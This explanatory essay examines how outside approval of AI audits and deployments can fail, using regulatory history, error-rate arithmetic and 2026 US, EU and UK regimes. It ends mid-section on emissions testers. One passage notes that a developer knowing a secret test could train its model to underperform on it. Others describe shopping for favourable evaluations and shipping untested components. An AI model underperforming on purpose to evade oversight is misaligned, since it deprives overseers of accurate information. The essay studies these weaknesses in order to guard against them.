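# How prior approval of AI audits and deployments by outside authorities can fail

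## What is prior approval, and in what ways can it fail?

Prior approval is a rule or practice under which an activity may start only after an outside body has consented to it. In the United States, a drug company must get consent from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a new medicine, and an aircraft maker must get consent from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) before selling a new type of airliner. Similarly, a company might need permission to release an AI system to the public, or merely to test one. The *approver* is the outside body, public or private, that gives or withholds consent. The *applicant* is the company or researcher asking for it, and a *deployment licence* is permission to release an AI system to users or put it into service.

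*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) compares prior approval with punishment after the fact. A supervisory authority can fine a developer that has broken a safety standard, whereas a licensing authority prevents a developer from starting until the developer has shown that it meets the standard. Licences are common in air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking, and Anderljung and colleagues would reserve them for the riskiest AI activities.

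Modern drug approval in the US grew out of a disaster that punishment came too late to prevent. *Certified Safe* (2024) recounts that in 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company shipped 633 crates of a liquid medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide, after its own laboratory had checked the flavour, appearance and fragrance. The liquid contained diethylene glycol, a poison, and killed more than 100 people. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring firms to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

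Prior approval depends on a judgement that the approver forms before the public has used the product, and other people may check less carefully because an official has already looked. Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff (2009), in *Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence*, asked whether approval affects consumers' initial confidence in a product as well as the product's safety and quality. If it does, a bad approver can be worse than none, because people then trust products they might otherwise have treated with suspicion.

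### Four things an authority can approve

"The regulator approved it" can mean at least four things. Suppose a developer wants to sell a new frontier model, Heron, as an assistant that browses the web and runs code, and the rules require approval at four points. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time.

The first approval is accreditation, which officially recognizes that an auditor is competent and independent enough to carry out third-party audits. In a third-party audit, an outside body checks a developer's systems, practices or claims against stated criteria. The accreditation body looks at the audit firm's staff, procedures and conflicts of interest. It has never seen Heron, and it may have made its decision several years before the firm examines Heron.

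The test plan comes next. It lists the evaluations (tests of what an AI system can do or how it behaves), the version of Heron to test and the access the auditors will get. In a real example from EU law, Article 60 of the AI Act (as reproduced by activemind.legal) requires a market surveillance authority to approve the plan for testing certain high-risk systems in real-world conditions, and 30 days of silence from the authority can count as approval. Whoever approves Heron's plan relies on the developer's account of how customers will use the product. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) shows that if the audit draws its test cases from the mix of uses the applicant declared, an applicant who overstates the easy uses becomes more likely to pass without changing the product.

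The audit firm then runs the tests and issues a sign-off, a formal statement that Heron meets the criteria. The authority reads a report, probably without repeating the tests, and decides whether to accept the result. The auditors in turn rely on the developer, more heavily in some kinds of audit than in others. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors spend a few weeks with the model, mostly through the kind of interface customers use, and largely take the company's statements at face value. Such an audit can find dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, but not a system the company has not mentioned.

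The last step is the deployment licence. In granting it, the authority relies on the audit result and on the developer's assurance that the version of Heron it ships is the one the auditors tested. Customers and insurers rely on the licence, and most of them will never read the audit report.

Now suppose the web browser was unfinished when the audit firm wrote the plan, so the plan covered Heron without it. The firm followed the plan and reported accurately, and the authority found nothing wrong with the report. The developer then shipped Heron with the browser, which lets it do something dangerous. The licence was a mistake, even though nobody lied and an official checking any one of the first three consents would find little to object to. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls this kind of mistake an abstraction error, in which someone tests one component and draws a conclusion about the whole.

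Regimes divide this work differently. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, split an audit into three steps (developing it, collecting the evidence and judging the evidence) and looked at who takes each step in nine high-risk regimes. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three. For radio-frequency devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence on security, and public bodies judge only the auditors. A buyer who sees an official mark on both an aircraft and a radio could easily assume that the government had examined both. The study does not measure which arrangement works better.

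An approver can also step in before any of Heron's four consents. *Certified Safe* proposes a sequence for frontier AI that borrows from the FAA. The regulator authorises training before it begins. During training, the regulator and developer agree on requirements and on an experiment to show that each is met. The developer then runs the experiments, the regulator checks them, and a deployment card sets out the conditions of release. Anderljung and colleagues' reason for starting so early is that thieves can steal a model before release and developers often use models internally long before the public does.

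### False approval and false refusal

An approver makes a false approval by consenting to something it should have refused, and a false refusal by withholding consent from something that should have gone ahead. No approval standard eliminates the risk of both errors. Carpenter and Ting (2007), in *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, count delay as a form of false refusal, since people who wait for a good product go without its benefits in the meantime. Chaudhuri and Lo describe the choice in medicine as one between exposing patients to an ineffective drug with dangerous side effects and denying them a safe and effective one.

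The harm from a wrongful approval is easier to trace than the harm from a wrongful refusal. If the authority wrongly licenses Heron and a criminal uses it to break into a hospital's network, there is a victim, a date and a log file, and a journalist can find out who signed the licence. If the authority wrongly refuses Heron, a doctor at the same hospital may miss a dangerous combination of drugs that Heron would have helped to spot. The patient who suffers has no reason to connect her illness with a decision about software she has never heard of.

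Critics of the FDA have built a case on this asymmetry. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, an openly hostile essay, argues that officials lean towards refusal because only the victims of a wrong approval are identifiable. It quotes Henry Miller, a physician who worked at the agency from 1979 to 1994 and led the review of genetically engineered human insulin. His team was ready to recommend approval after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. By his account, his supervisor agreed that the evidence was compelling but would not sign, because a quick approval would look terrible if anything went wrong. This is one man's recollection in a partisan text, but the incentive it describes is plausible. It is much less clear how strongly that incentive affects a private auditor, whom the public may never hear of.

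A false approval surfaces quickly when the harm is unusual and slowly when it resembles harm that happens anyway. The essay is therefore too optimistic in claiming that false approvals correct themselves because bad outcomes bring complaints, lawsuits and medical review. Merck withdrew its arthritis drug Vioxx in September 2004, after a trial in patients with colon polyps had shown a doubling of heart attacks and strokes. In a controversial memorandum, the FDA epidemiologist David Graham attributed between 27,000 and 55,000 deaths from 1999 to 2003 to the drug. Many people have heart attacks without taking any such drug, so no single death pointed to Vioxx, and it took a controlled trial to expose the pattern. The harm from an AI system that made fraudulent emails slightly more convincing would probably surface slowly too.

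False refusals are even harder to count. The standard example is the late arrival in the United States of beta-blockers, a class of heart drugs. William Wardell, a physician, estimated that the delay of one of them, alprenolol, led to more than 10,000 American deaths a year. Carpenter and Ting repeat the figure but warn that Wardell did not use a rigorous statistical method and that they know of no replication. Graham's death toll is also uncertain, but he could at least start from people who had taken the drug, while Wardell had to estimate how many people who had not taken alprenolol would have lived if they had.

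### Lax approvers and poorly informed ones

For someone relying on an approval, the useful figure is how many of the approved systems are unsafe. deVadoss, whose preprint uses only synthetic data, calls the fraction of certified deployments that are unacceptable arguably the quantity a regulator cares about. It depends on three things. Let p be the share of applications that are unsafe, d the chance that the approver refuses an unsafe one, and f the chance that it refuses a safe one. An application is unsafe and gets through with probability p(1−d). It is safe and gets through with probability (1−p)(1−f). The share of unsafe systems among those approved is therefore

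p(1−d) / [p(1−d) + (1−p)(1−f)]

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 applications where p is 10%, 100 are unsafe and 900 are safe.

| Approver | d | f | Unsafe systems approved | Safe systems approved | Safe systems refused | Unsafe share of approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 80% | 10% | 20 | 810 | 90 | 2.4% |
| About the same knowledge, lower bar | 50% | 2% | 50 | 882 | 18 | 5.4% |
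| Refuses half at random | 50% | 50% | 50 | 450 | 450 | 10% |
| Refuses nine in ten at random | 90% | 90% | 10 | 90 | 810 | 10% |
| Approves everything unread | 0% | 0% | 100 | 900 | 0 | 10% |

The approver with the lower bar is lax. It can tell good applications from bad about as well as the competent approver can, but it demands too little. Suppose both give every application a danger score. Safe applications average zero and unsafe ones about 2.1, and scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one. An approver that refuses everything above 1.3 gets roughly the results in the first row. With a cut-off of 2.05, the same scores give roughly the results in the second row, with more than twice as many unsafe systems on the market.

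An approver that approves everything without reading it is even more lax, and its approvals are as uninformative as coin tosses. An outsider who put the chance that a system was unsafe at 10% before the decision should still put it at 10% after the approval.

The coin-tosser is too poorly informed to tell good applications from bad, so making it stricter does not improve the quality of what it approves, as the fourth row shows. A strict coin-tosser does keep 90 out of 100 unsafe systems off the market, but only by keeping off 810 safe ones as well, and a ban would do the same job at less expense.

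Most approvers presumably know something but not a lot. Such an approver can partly make up for its limited knowledge by being stricter, but it then has to refuse many safe systems. Suppose unsafe applications score only half a unit higher than safe ones. If the approver refuses 10% of safe systems, 8.8% of the systems it approves are unsafe, which is barely better than approving at random. To lower that share to 6.4%, it has to refuse half of all safe systems, and it still does worse than the lax approver with good information.

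The remedy therefore depends on whether the approver is lax or ignorant. Pressure to set a stricter standard will improve a lax approver, but it will mostly make an ignorant one refuse more applications. Outsiders struggle to tell the two apart, because d and f are hard to observe. Even the competent approver in the table refuses 170 applications, of which 90 are safe. Observers can count accidents among the 830 approved systems, but the refused ones never reach the public, so nobody finds out that more than half of them would have been fine.

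The formula also treats p as fixed, but p can change with the approver's reputation. Carpenter and Ting model a firm that knows more about its product than the regulator does. The firm can run experiments that the regulator sees, submit the product or give up, and it chooses by anticipating what the regulator will do. Experiments and submissions both cost money. In their model, the regulator can deter firms from submitting the worst products but cannot screen out those just below its standard. Suppose, with invented numbers, that word of the lower bar attracts enough bad applications to double p from 10% to 20%. The unsafe share among approved systems then rises from 5.4% to 11.3%, which is higher than the unsafe share of the original applications. If the competent approver instead deters half of the bad applications, p falls to about 5% and the unsafe share among the systems it approves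 falls from 2.4% to 1.2%.

### When a second sign-off adds little

The competent approver misses 20% of unsafe systems, so a natural response is to add a second check. If the two checks are independent and each misses 20% of unsafe systems, only 4% get past both (20% of 20%). Four unsafe systems then get through instead of 20, and the unsafe share of approvals falls from 2.4% to about 0.5%. But more safe systems are refused too. If either checker can block a system and each wrongly refuses 10% of safe ones, together they refuse 19%.

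But if the second checker only reads the first one's report, the pair still misses 20%, because the report leaves out whatever the first checker missed. Similarly, Heron received four official consents, but people outside the company examined the model only once.

In the common case, which lies between these extremes, two auditors work separately but share a source of error. If one unsafe system in ten has a fault that the agreed test plan cannot reveal, and each auditor still misses 20% of unsafe systems overall, together they would miss about 11%, nearly three times the figure for independent checks. Adding a third auditor who works from the same plan could not bring the figure below 10%.

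Error rates also depend on how many approvals an application needs. Carpenter and Ting summarise earlier work finding that checks in series, where an application must pass every one, reduce false approvals and increase false refusals. Checks in parallel, where any one approval is enough, do the opposite. Applying again after a refusal works like a parallel check, because the applicant needs to succeed only once. deVadoss makes this point about AI deployments that lose their certificate and apply again. If an unacceptable system has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck, and the attempts are independent, its chance of passing at least once in ten attempts is about 40%.

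Hospitals offer some evidence on how often second checks are independent. Many require two nurses to check a medicine before a patient gets it. For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2021), observers in a children's hospital watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses. The rules required a double-check for 3,563 of these. In 92.5% of those cases the second nurse's check was "primed", meaning the first nurse had shared information that could influence it. Only 36 checks, or 1.0%, were independent. The researchers found no significant link between the mandatory checks and fewer errors (odds ratio 0.89, 95% interval 0.65 to 1.21), though the interval is wide enough to allow for a modest benefit. Errors were less likely when nurses chose to double-check without having to (odds ratio 0.71). This may be because voluntary checks are more serious, or because the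 nurses who volunteer are more careful anyway, and an observational study cannot easily separate the two. With only 36 independent checks, the study also provides almost no evidence on how well independent checking works.

Primed checks have mundane causes. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, reviewed 14 studies and found that interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a free second nurse all hinder double-checking. They also cite earlier work in which each nurse relies on the other, and junior nurses hesitate to question a senior colleague. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an ethnographic study of children's wards, describes the two-signature process as "performative at best". One nurse, asked about repeating the check on an unchanged dose, replied that "it was right on Wednesday, it's still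 right today".

The hospital figures do not apply to AI audits, because checking a dose takes minutes and auditing an AI model takes weeks or months. But the same temptation plausibly exists, especially when a developer returns with a slightly updated model and last year's report is still on file. *Frontier AI Auditing* requires independent verification by several teams "with no shared dependencies" only at the highest of its four levels, and suggests that such audits might become feasible in late 2027 if significant investment starts soon.

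## Which AI audits and deployments need outside approval today?

Nobody has to collect Heron's four consents in real life. As of December 2026, a developer can release a frontier model in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom without a deployment licence. China, however, requires developers to file some public AI services with the authorities before launch.

Western law requires outside approval only in narrow cases. In the EU, an authority must approve certain real-world tests of AI systems, and from December 2027 an outside body will have to certify some biometric systems before sale. The US federal government has set up a review that is legally voluntary, though some critics doubt that developers are free to skip it in practice.

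| Regime | Subject of the review | Reviewer | Evidence | Time allowed | Binding? | If the reviewer is silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, Executive Order 14409 | Frontier models with advanced cyber abilities | Federal officials | Access to the model and a classified benchmark | Up to 30 days | No | No rule in the order; the developer may release |
| US, White House accord | Model safety at six companies | An auditor that each company hires | Not specified in the announced milestones | Companies to hire auditors by 31 December 2026 | No | No announced milestone ties release to the audit |
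| EU, Article 60 | Plans for testing some high-risk systems in real-world conditions | National market surveillance authority | The developer's plan | 30 days | Yes | Approval by default, unless national law has no such rule |
| EU, some biometric systems | The system and the developer's quality management | Notified body | Documents and data, then tests if needed | No deadline in the AI Act | From 2 December 2027 | No certificate, so no sale |

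### Washington's voluntary review

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. He gave officials 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' cyber abilities and to design a voluntary review with developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask whether a model it is still building will qualify and, if so, can give the government access to it for up to 30 days.

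In the order, these are the 30 days before the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", which may be long before the public gets it. Press reports usually describe them as the 30 days before release. According to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*, a law firm's commentary, Anthropic had released Mythos, a model that is good at finding and exploiting software flaws, to roughly 50 organisations and announced an expansion to 200 on the day Trump signed the order. If Heron took the same route, officials would see it before the first 50 organisations did, and the developer could keep changing it for months before the public launch. Earlier drafts of the order reportedly gave the government 90 days.

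The order has no procedure for a verdict. Section 3, which sets up the review, does not mention approving a model, refusing one or attaching conditions, and it ends by ruling out any reading that would authorise a mandatory licence, "preclearance" or permit. After 30 days of silence from officials, the developer is therefore as free to release Heron as it was on day one. It could also leave the review early, but it could not use the order to make a court hurry the officials up, because a later clause denies everyone an enforceable right under the order.

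How the review works in practice is harder to establish, because the administration decided not to publish the framework that leading AI companies agreed to at the White House in early August. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and on 13 October, according to Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*. Most of what outsiders know comes from unnamed sources. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported that the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and present national security risks, but that neither the capabilities nor the risks are clearly defined. This may be broader than the order, whose benchmark measures only cyber abilities and so would not cover a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone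 make a pathogen.

The framework appears to leave out open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run them. Nolan found disagreement about who gains from this. Companies trying to catch up with the leaders would face fewer hurdles, but customers might prefer closed models that they regard as government-approved. The models left out would include the Chinese ones that, by her account, worry Washington most.

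Companies were reportedly told to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible, which reduces the risk that officials test one version and the public gets another. A mixed group of administration officials runs the review, with no single agency in charge. Nolan also cites a report by the news outlet Axios that submitted models will be kept in high-security environments, with limited access for the company's own employees. If that is right, the review restricts internal use as well as release, which would address one of Anderljung and colleagues' concerns. It would also hinder a company that relies on its newest model for its own research.

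Keeping the test itself secret makes sense because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to do badly on them and escape the designation. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that some technical detail should stay classified, but objects that a developer cannot predict whether the review will cover its model. She points out that export controls on encryption long relied on published thresholds, such as key length in bits, while the government kept its own methods of assessment secret. The comparison holds only in part, because a company can read a key length off its own product but has no comparable unit for a model's skill at hacking.

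Rules usually use computing power as a substitute for measuring a model's ability. Several American proposals set the threshold at 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps used in training a model, and the EU sets it at 10²⁵. A developer knows before training starts whether a model will cross the threshold. De Mooy treats the threshold only as a screen for deciding which models deserve a closer look, because more efficient algorithms get more ability out of the same computation, and later training can change what a model can do while adding too little computation to cross the threshold. She would pair a public screen like this with secret tests.

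Critics also dispute how voluntary the review is. Conner calls it a "de facto" licensing system, and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, described it to Nolan in almost the same words. De Mooy thinks companies probably calculate that resisting would hurt them more than complying. During the eight weeks officials spent designing the framework, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in stages over two weeks, and the government used an export control order to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days. That order relied on a different legal power, so it does not make the review compulsory, but it gives developers a reason to worry about skipping the review. Still, the critics are inferring pressure from the order of events, and outsiders could not easily tell a company that felt pressured from one that joined willingly.

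De Mooy expects the government to let companies say that their models successfully completed the 30-day security review. A hospital that hears this about Heron might assume that officials had found it safe, although the order doesn't require them to determine that. The hospital could not look up the standard, and the administration reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing centre, to stop publishing its assessments of models. Outsiders don't know how many models the officials objected to, or why, so they can't tell whether the reviewers are competent, lax or poorly informed.

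There is no published way for developers to challenge a decision, and there are no published criteria for organisations that want early access. By De Mooy's count, roughly 100 organisations had early access in August. Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of the proposed FRONTIER Act, wants Congress to move oversight to a civilian agency, where people can see and question it.

### The accord and the task force

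The second federal arrangement is the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed with the White House at the end of September. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a self-regulatory plan built around internal controls and independent audits. It is voluntary, although Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force.

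The first deadlines came from a meeting on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), by 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and the companies are to announce how they will introduce controls that stop models from getting into digital or technical systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for those controls are due on 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

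The auditors will therefore start work up to a month before the minimum standards are in place. An auditor who starts on 1 January may have to use criteria that the company is still writing. The early start may simply give auditors time to learn how the company works. But if the standards remain internal to each company, two auditors could sign off on very different levels of safety, and an outsider who saw only the sign-offs would not know. None of the announced milestones requires a release to wait for the auditor or provides for an official body to check the auditor's competence.

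The accord's main overseer is the Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the force adopted its charter on 15 October and that the charter gives it until mid-February 2027 to decide how the government should handle the technology. Clayton and the National Cyber Director will run a working group on the accord. Another member is building a system for companies to report breaches and other problems, and the leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification".

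 The force does not approve models, and its first meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules.

A day later, three federal agencies published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, these include using independent external auditors and doing a structured risk assessment before each training run, evaluation or deployment. Each of these steps should start only once leadership is satisfied, which resembles prior approval except that the approval comes from inside the company.

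### California and Illinois

California approves AI auditors but does not license models. SB 813 provides for a voluntary credential for independent verification organisations, which check AI systems or developers. AB 1405 covers AI auditors' registration and conflicts of interest. Both concern the first of Heron's four consents. A buyer who learns that an auditor holds a Californian credential has not yet learnt anything about the model.

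Conflict rules and credentials also address different failures. An auditor who hopes to sell the developer other services has a reason to be lax, and a conflict rule can remove that reason. But an auditor with no conflict may still be unable to recognise a dangerous model. A credential can help with that only if the state tests for the relevant skill before granting it. Registration alone is weaker, because a register can list auditors whose skill nobody has tested.

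Illinois's SB 315 also concerns audits. A required audit amounts to prior approval only if the model can't be released until the auditor signs off. Otherwise the model may already be in use when a bad report arrives, and the report can only justify action after release.

### The European Union

EU law contains the clearest examples of legally required approval, but they do not cover the release of frontier models. Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, the developer of a general-purpose model whose training compute crosses the threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations must notify the European Commission within two weeks. The Commission can later evaluate the model and fine the developer, but the developer can release the model without its permission.

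The Act is stricter about systems it classes as high-risk because of their use, such as software that screens job applicants, marks exams or assesses creditworthiness. Under Article 60, a developer that wants to test such a system in real-world conditions before selling it, outside a regulatory sandbox, must submit a plan to the market surveillance authority of the country concerned and get its approval for both the plan and the test. The test can last up to six months and be extended once by up to six more. Participants must generally give informed consent, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. The authority can inspect without warning and can stop the test.

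The developer usually needs no outside approval to sell the same software. For most of the high-risk uses on the Act's list, it checks its own system against the requirements and declares that the system complies. A company could therefore need an authority's approval to test its recruitment software on 200 volunteers, but not to sell it to 200 employers. Many more people are at risk after the sale, although there is some logic to requiring approval for a test, which exposes people to an unfinished product.

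Biometric systems are the main exception on that list. They include systems that identify people at a distance or infer their emotions. A developer may assess such a system itself if it has fully applied official European standards. If no such standards exist, or the developer has applied them only in part, a notified body must assess the system. The developer can generally choose which one, but when the police or immigration authorities are to use the system, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

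The notified body first examines the developer's quality management and technical documentation, and it can access the training and test data. If the developer's tests do not satisfy it, it runs its own. It can access the trained model only on a reasoned request, after other reasonable ways of checking have proved insufficient. A certificate lasts up to four years, and a substantial modification requires a new assessment. If Heron had been a biometric system, adding the browser after the audit might well have required one. A developer can appeal against a notified body's decision, but the published American order does not provide for appeals.

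AI also counts as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, such as a lift, that already needs an outside assessment. The assessor then checks the AI requirements as part of that assessment.

Most of this has not yet taken effect. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

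### The United Kingdom

The United Kingdom has no statutory regime for approving frontier models. Its AI Security Institute tests them, and Nolan describes cybersecurity evaluations it ran in July 2026 on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But the institute has no statutory power to demand access to a model, and developers do not need its consent to release one.

### When silence counts as consent

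Of these regimes, only Article 60 treats an AI test as approved if the authority does not respond within 30 days. Where national law does not provide for tacit approval, however, the developer must wait for authorisation, so an unanswered application is enough to start a test in some EU countries but not others.

The Act also treats silence as approval when notified bodies are designated. After a national authority proposes a body, the Commission and the other member states have two weeks to object if the body has an accreditation certificate, and two months if it relies on other documents. If nobody objects, the body can start work. The national authority has already examined the body by then, so silence is less worrying here than under Article 60, where it is possible that no official has opened the file.

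If an authority's silence counts as refusal, a slow authority keeps applicants and their would-be customers waiting, whereas if silence counts as approval, the risk passes to the people who encounter the system. The competent approver from the earlier example, which approved 20 unsafe systems out of 1,000 applications, shows roughly how large that risk is. If it fails to answer one application in five and those are approved by default, it still catches 80% of the unsafe systems it examines, but 36 now get through, including 20 from the 200 applications that nobody read. The unsafe share of approvals rises from 2.4% to 4.2%. The true figure could be higher, because this calculation assumes that the unread applications are typical, and an authority may well take longest over the ones that are hardest to judge.

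Article 60's other conditions limit the damage from a test approved by default. The test ends after some months, its effects must be reversible, and the authority can still intervene after the 30-day deadline. A deployment licence granted by default would be riskier, particularly for an open-weight model, because a developer cannot recall copies that other people have downloaded.

De Mooy nevertheless wants the American review to end in release by default. To hold a model back for longer, officials would have to invoke a specific legal power and give their reasons. This would protect developers from an indefinite wait, which is a real danger when nobody has defined when the 30 days start or what justifies an extension. But a model could then have "completed the review" whether officials had examined it closely or not at all. De Mooy also asks for annual figures on how many models were reviewed,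 how long each review took and how it ended. If those figures listed expired reviews separately, customers could at least see how often officials had run out of time.

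## Do approvers become lax when applicants choose and pay them?

Under the White House accord, each company hires its own auditor, and under the EU's AI Act, the maker of a biometric system can generally choose its notified body. These approvers depend on applicants for income, so they may apply weaker standards than they would if someone else paid them.

The pressure to be lenient builds up over repeated audits. An applicant picks a checker and pays its fee. If the checker refuses approval, the applicant has to fix the product or delay its sale, and either may cost far more than the audit did. The next year, the applicant can hire a more lenient checker. As strict checkers lose clients to lenient rivals, those that want to survive learn what kind of report clients expect, without anyone having to offer a bribe or even discuss it.

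The prospect of future business can give an auditor a strong incentive to sign off falsely, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $20,000 on each yearly audit, and a client could bring it five more audits. If refusing to sign off cuts the chance of getting each of those audits from 90% to 30%, it costs the auditor $60,000 in expected profit. If a false sign-off has a 1% chance of being discovered, discovery would have to cost the auditor $6 million before refusing made financial sense. If the chance is 20%, $300,000 is enough. Penalties for dishonest auditors therefore have to be very large if nobody rechecks their work.

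### Shopping for a verdict

An applicant can also get a favourable verdict by asking several honest checkers and using the best answer. *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, a 2009 working paper by Skreta and Veldkamp, models this for credit ratings, the grades that agencies such as Moody's give to bonds and other debt. In the model, the seller of a security can collect several ratings and disclose only the most favourable before auctioning the security. Each agency's estimate is unbiased. If the security is simple, the estimates are similar and the seller gains little by collecting more. If it is complex, the estimates differ enough to make shopping worthwhile, and the ratings that buyers see are too high on average.

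Suppose a product deserves 60 points, the pass mark is 65, and each rater's errors follow a bell curve centred on zero. If the errors have a standard deviation of one point, the product has almost no chance of passing, even if the applicant tries three raters. If the standard deviation is ten points, one rater would pass it 31% of the time, and at least one of three independent raters would pass it 67% of the time, even though an investigator would find no laxity in any rater's work.

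Complexity may also explain when ratings became inflated. Tom McGuire, a former chief of Moody's whom Skreta and Veldkamp quote, said a bank that disagreed with an agency could "try its luck with a competitor". Sellers had been paying for ratings since the 1970s, but the upward bias appeared only in the years before the 2008 financial crisis. Skreta and Veldkamp suggest that the incentive to shop for ratings had no effect until securities became complicated enough. Their argument is theoretical, so it shows only that complexity could have caused the inflation.

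It seems easy for an AI developer to shop for a favourable evaluation. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Anka Reuel, a doctoral candidate at Stanford who studies AI evaluations, explained that results have more sources of variance when evaluators test a whole system instead of a single model, and more still when they test several interacting agents. Evaluators also told NPR that there are no standards for what their reports include or leave out. Heron's developer could therefore commission three evaluations and publicise the best one, unless the other two evaluators had kept the right to publish.

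### A randomised trial of pollution auditors

Ordinary records rarely show whether auditors become lax when clients pay them, because a high pass rate may only mean that the products are good. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) solved this problem in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* by having a second team measure the same pollution as the auditors. They ran a two-year randomised trial with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in India.

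Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. The plant hires and pays a private audit firm, whose staff are supposed to visit in three seasons of the year, measure air and water pollution, and report to both the plant and the regulator. The scheme had several safeguards on paper. Auditors needed relevant degrees and a new certificate every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off firms that filed inaccurate reports.

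Everyone involved nevertheless told the researchers that the scheme produced unreliable information. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the trial, cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and barely reviewed them. Industry then went to court to abolish the requirement, arguing that the regulator did not follow up the reports.

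The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a new arrangement, in which each plant had to use an auditor the researchers had picked at random. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to recheck a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the rechecks. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

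Near the end of the trial, the colleges also rechecked some plants still under the old arrangement. Auditors had reported 93% of these plants as meeting the limit for suspended particles, an air pollutant, but 59% of the rechecks exceeded it. The auditors' readings also clustered suspiciously just below the limit, with 73% falling between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the rechecked readings. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. Under the new arrangement, this fell by about 80%, to roughly 5%.

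Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at the same time, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when the plant was under the new arrangement. The auditors were lax rather than poorly informed, so more training would have done little. They could measure pollution competently, and did so much more often when their income did not depend on pleasing the plant and someone might check their work.

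Plants responded to the more honest reports by polluting less. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because waste water was cleaner. Air pollution showed no clear change. Part of the difference comes from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The share of readings within the limits rose by 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

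How the regulator responded to violations probably explains why emissions fell while compliance hardly changed. It issued closure warnings or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of cases where it was under one and a half times the limit. The dirtiest plants had good reason to fear an honest report and cleaned up, while plants slightly over the limit had less to fear from one.

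The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment, the higher fee and the rechecks together, so the trial cannot separate their effects. It does not show what would happen if plants kept choosing their auditors but a central fund paid them, or if plants kept paying but someone else chose. Duflo and colleagues doubt that the parts would work well alone. Auditors could take a higher fee and keep inventing readings if nobody checked, and a plant that could still choose its auditor would still look for a lenient one. The effect of the accuracy bonus can be partly separated because the bonus began only in the second year. Reported pollution then rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the trend, which suggests that the bonus helped, although the researchers did not randomise its timing.

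The new arrangement cost about $1,300 per plant. Duflo and colleagues put the benefits at $7,300 but call the figures far from definitive. They also warn that the rechecking teams might have begun to collude with auditors if the scheme had lasted longer.

A similar scheme for AI would be harder to run. A technician can repeat a pollution reading ten days later with the same kind of instrument, and the legal limit is a number. A second team could rerun tests on the same version of Heron, but two competent teams might disagree about what the results meant. A bonus for accuracy would therefore need an agreed answer to measure accuracy against. Learning how a developer works also takes time. For such complex settings, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for longer than a year.

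### Competition among emissions testers

If letting clients choose their approver puts pressure on approvers, more competition among approvers should increase that pressure. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, examined this using records of 28 million vehicle emissions tests at 11,423 licensed facilities in New York State. Most such facilities also service and repair cars. The state fixed the price of the test, so facilities could not use it to attract customers, but a driver who came back for repairs could be worth thousands of dollars a year.

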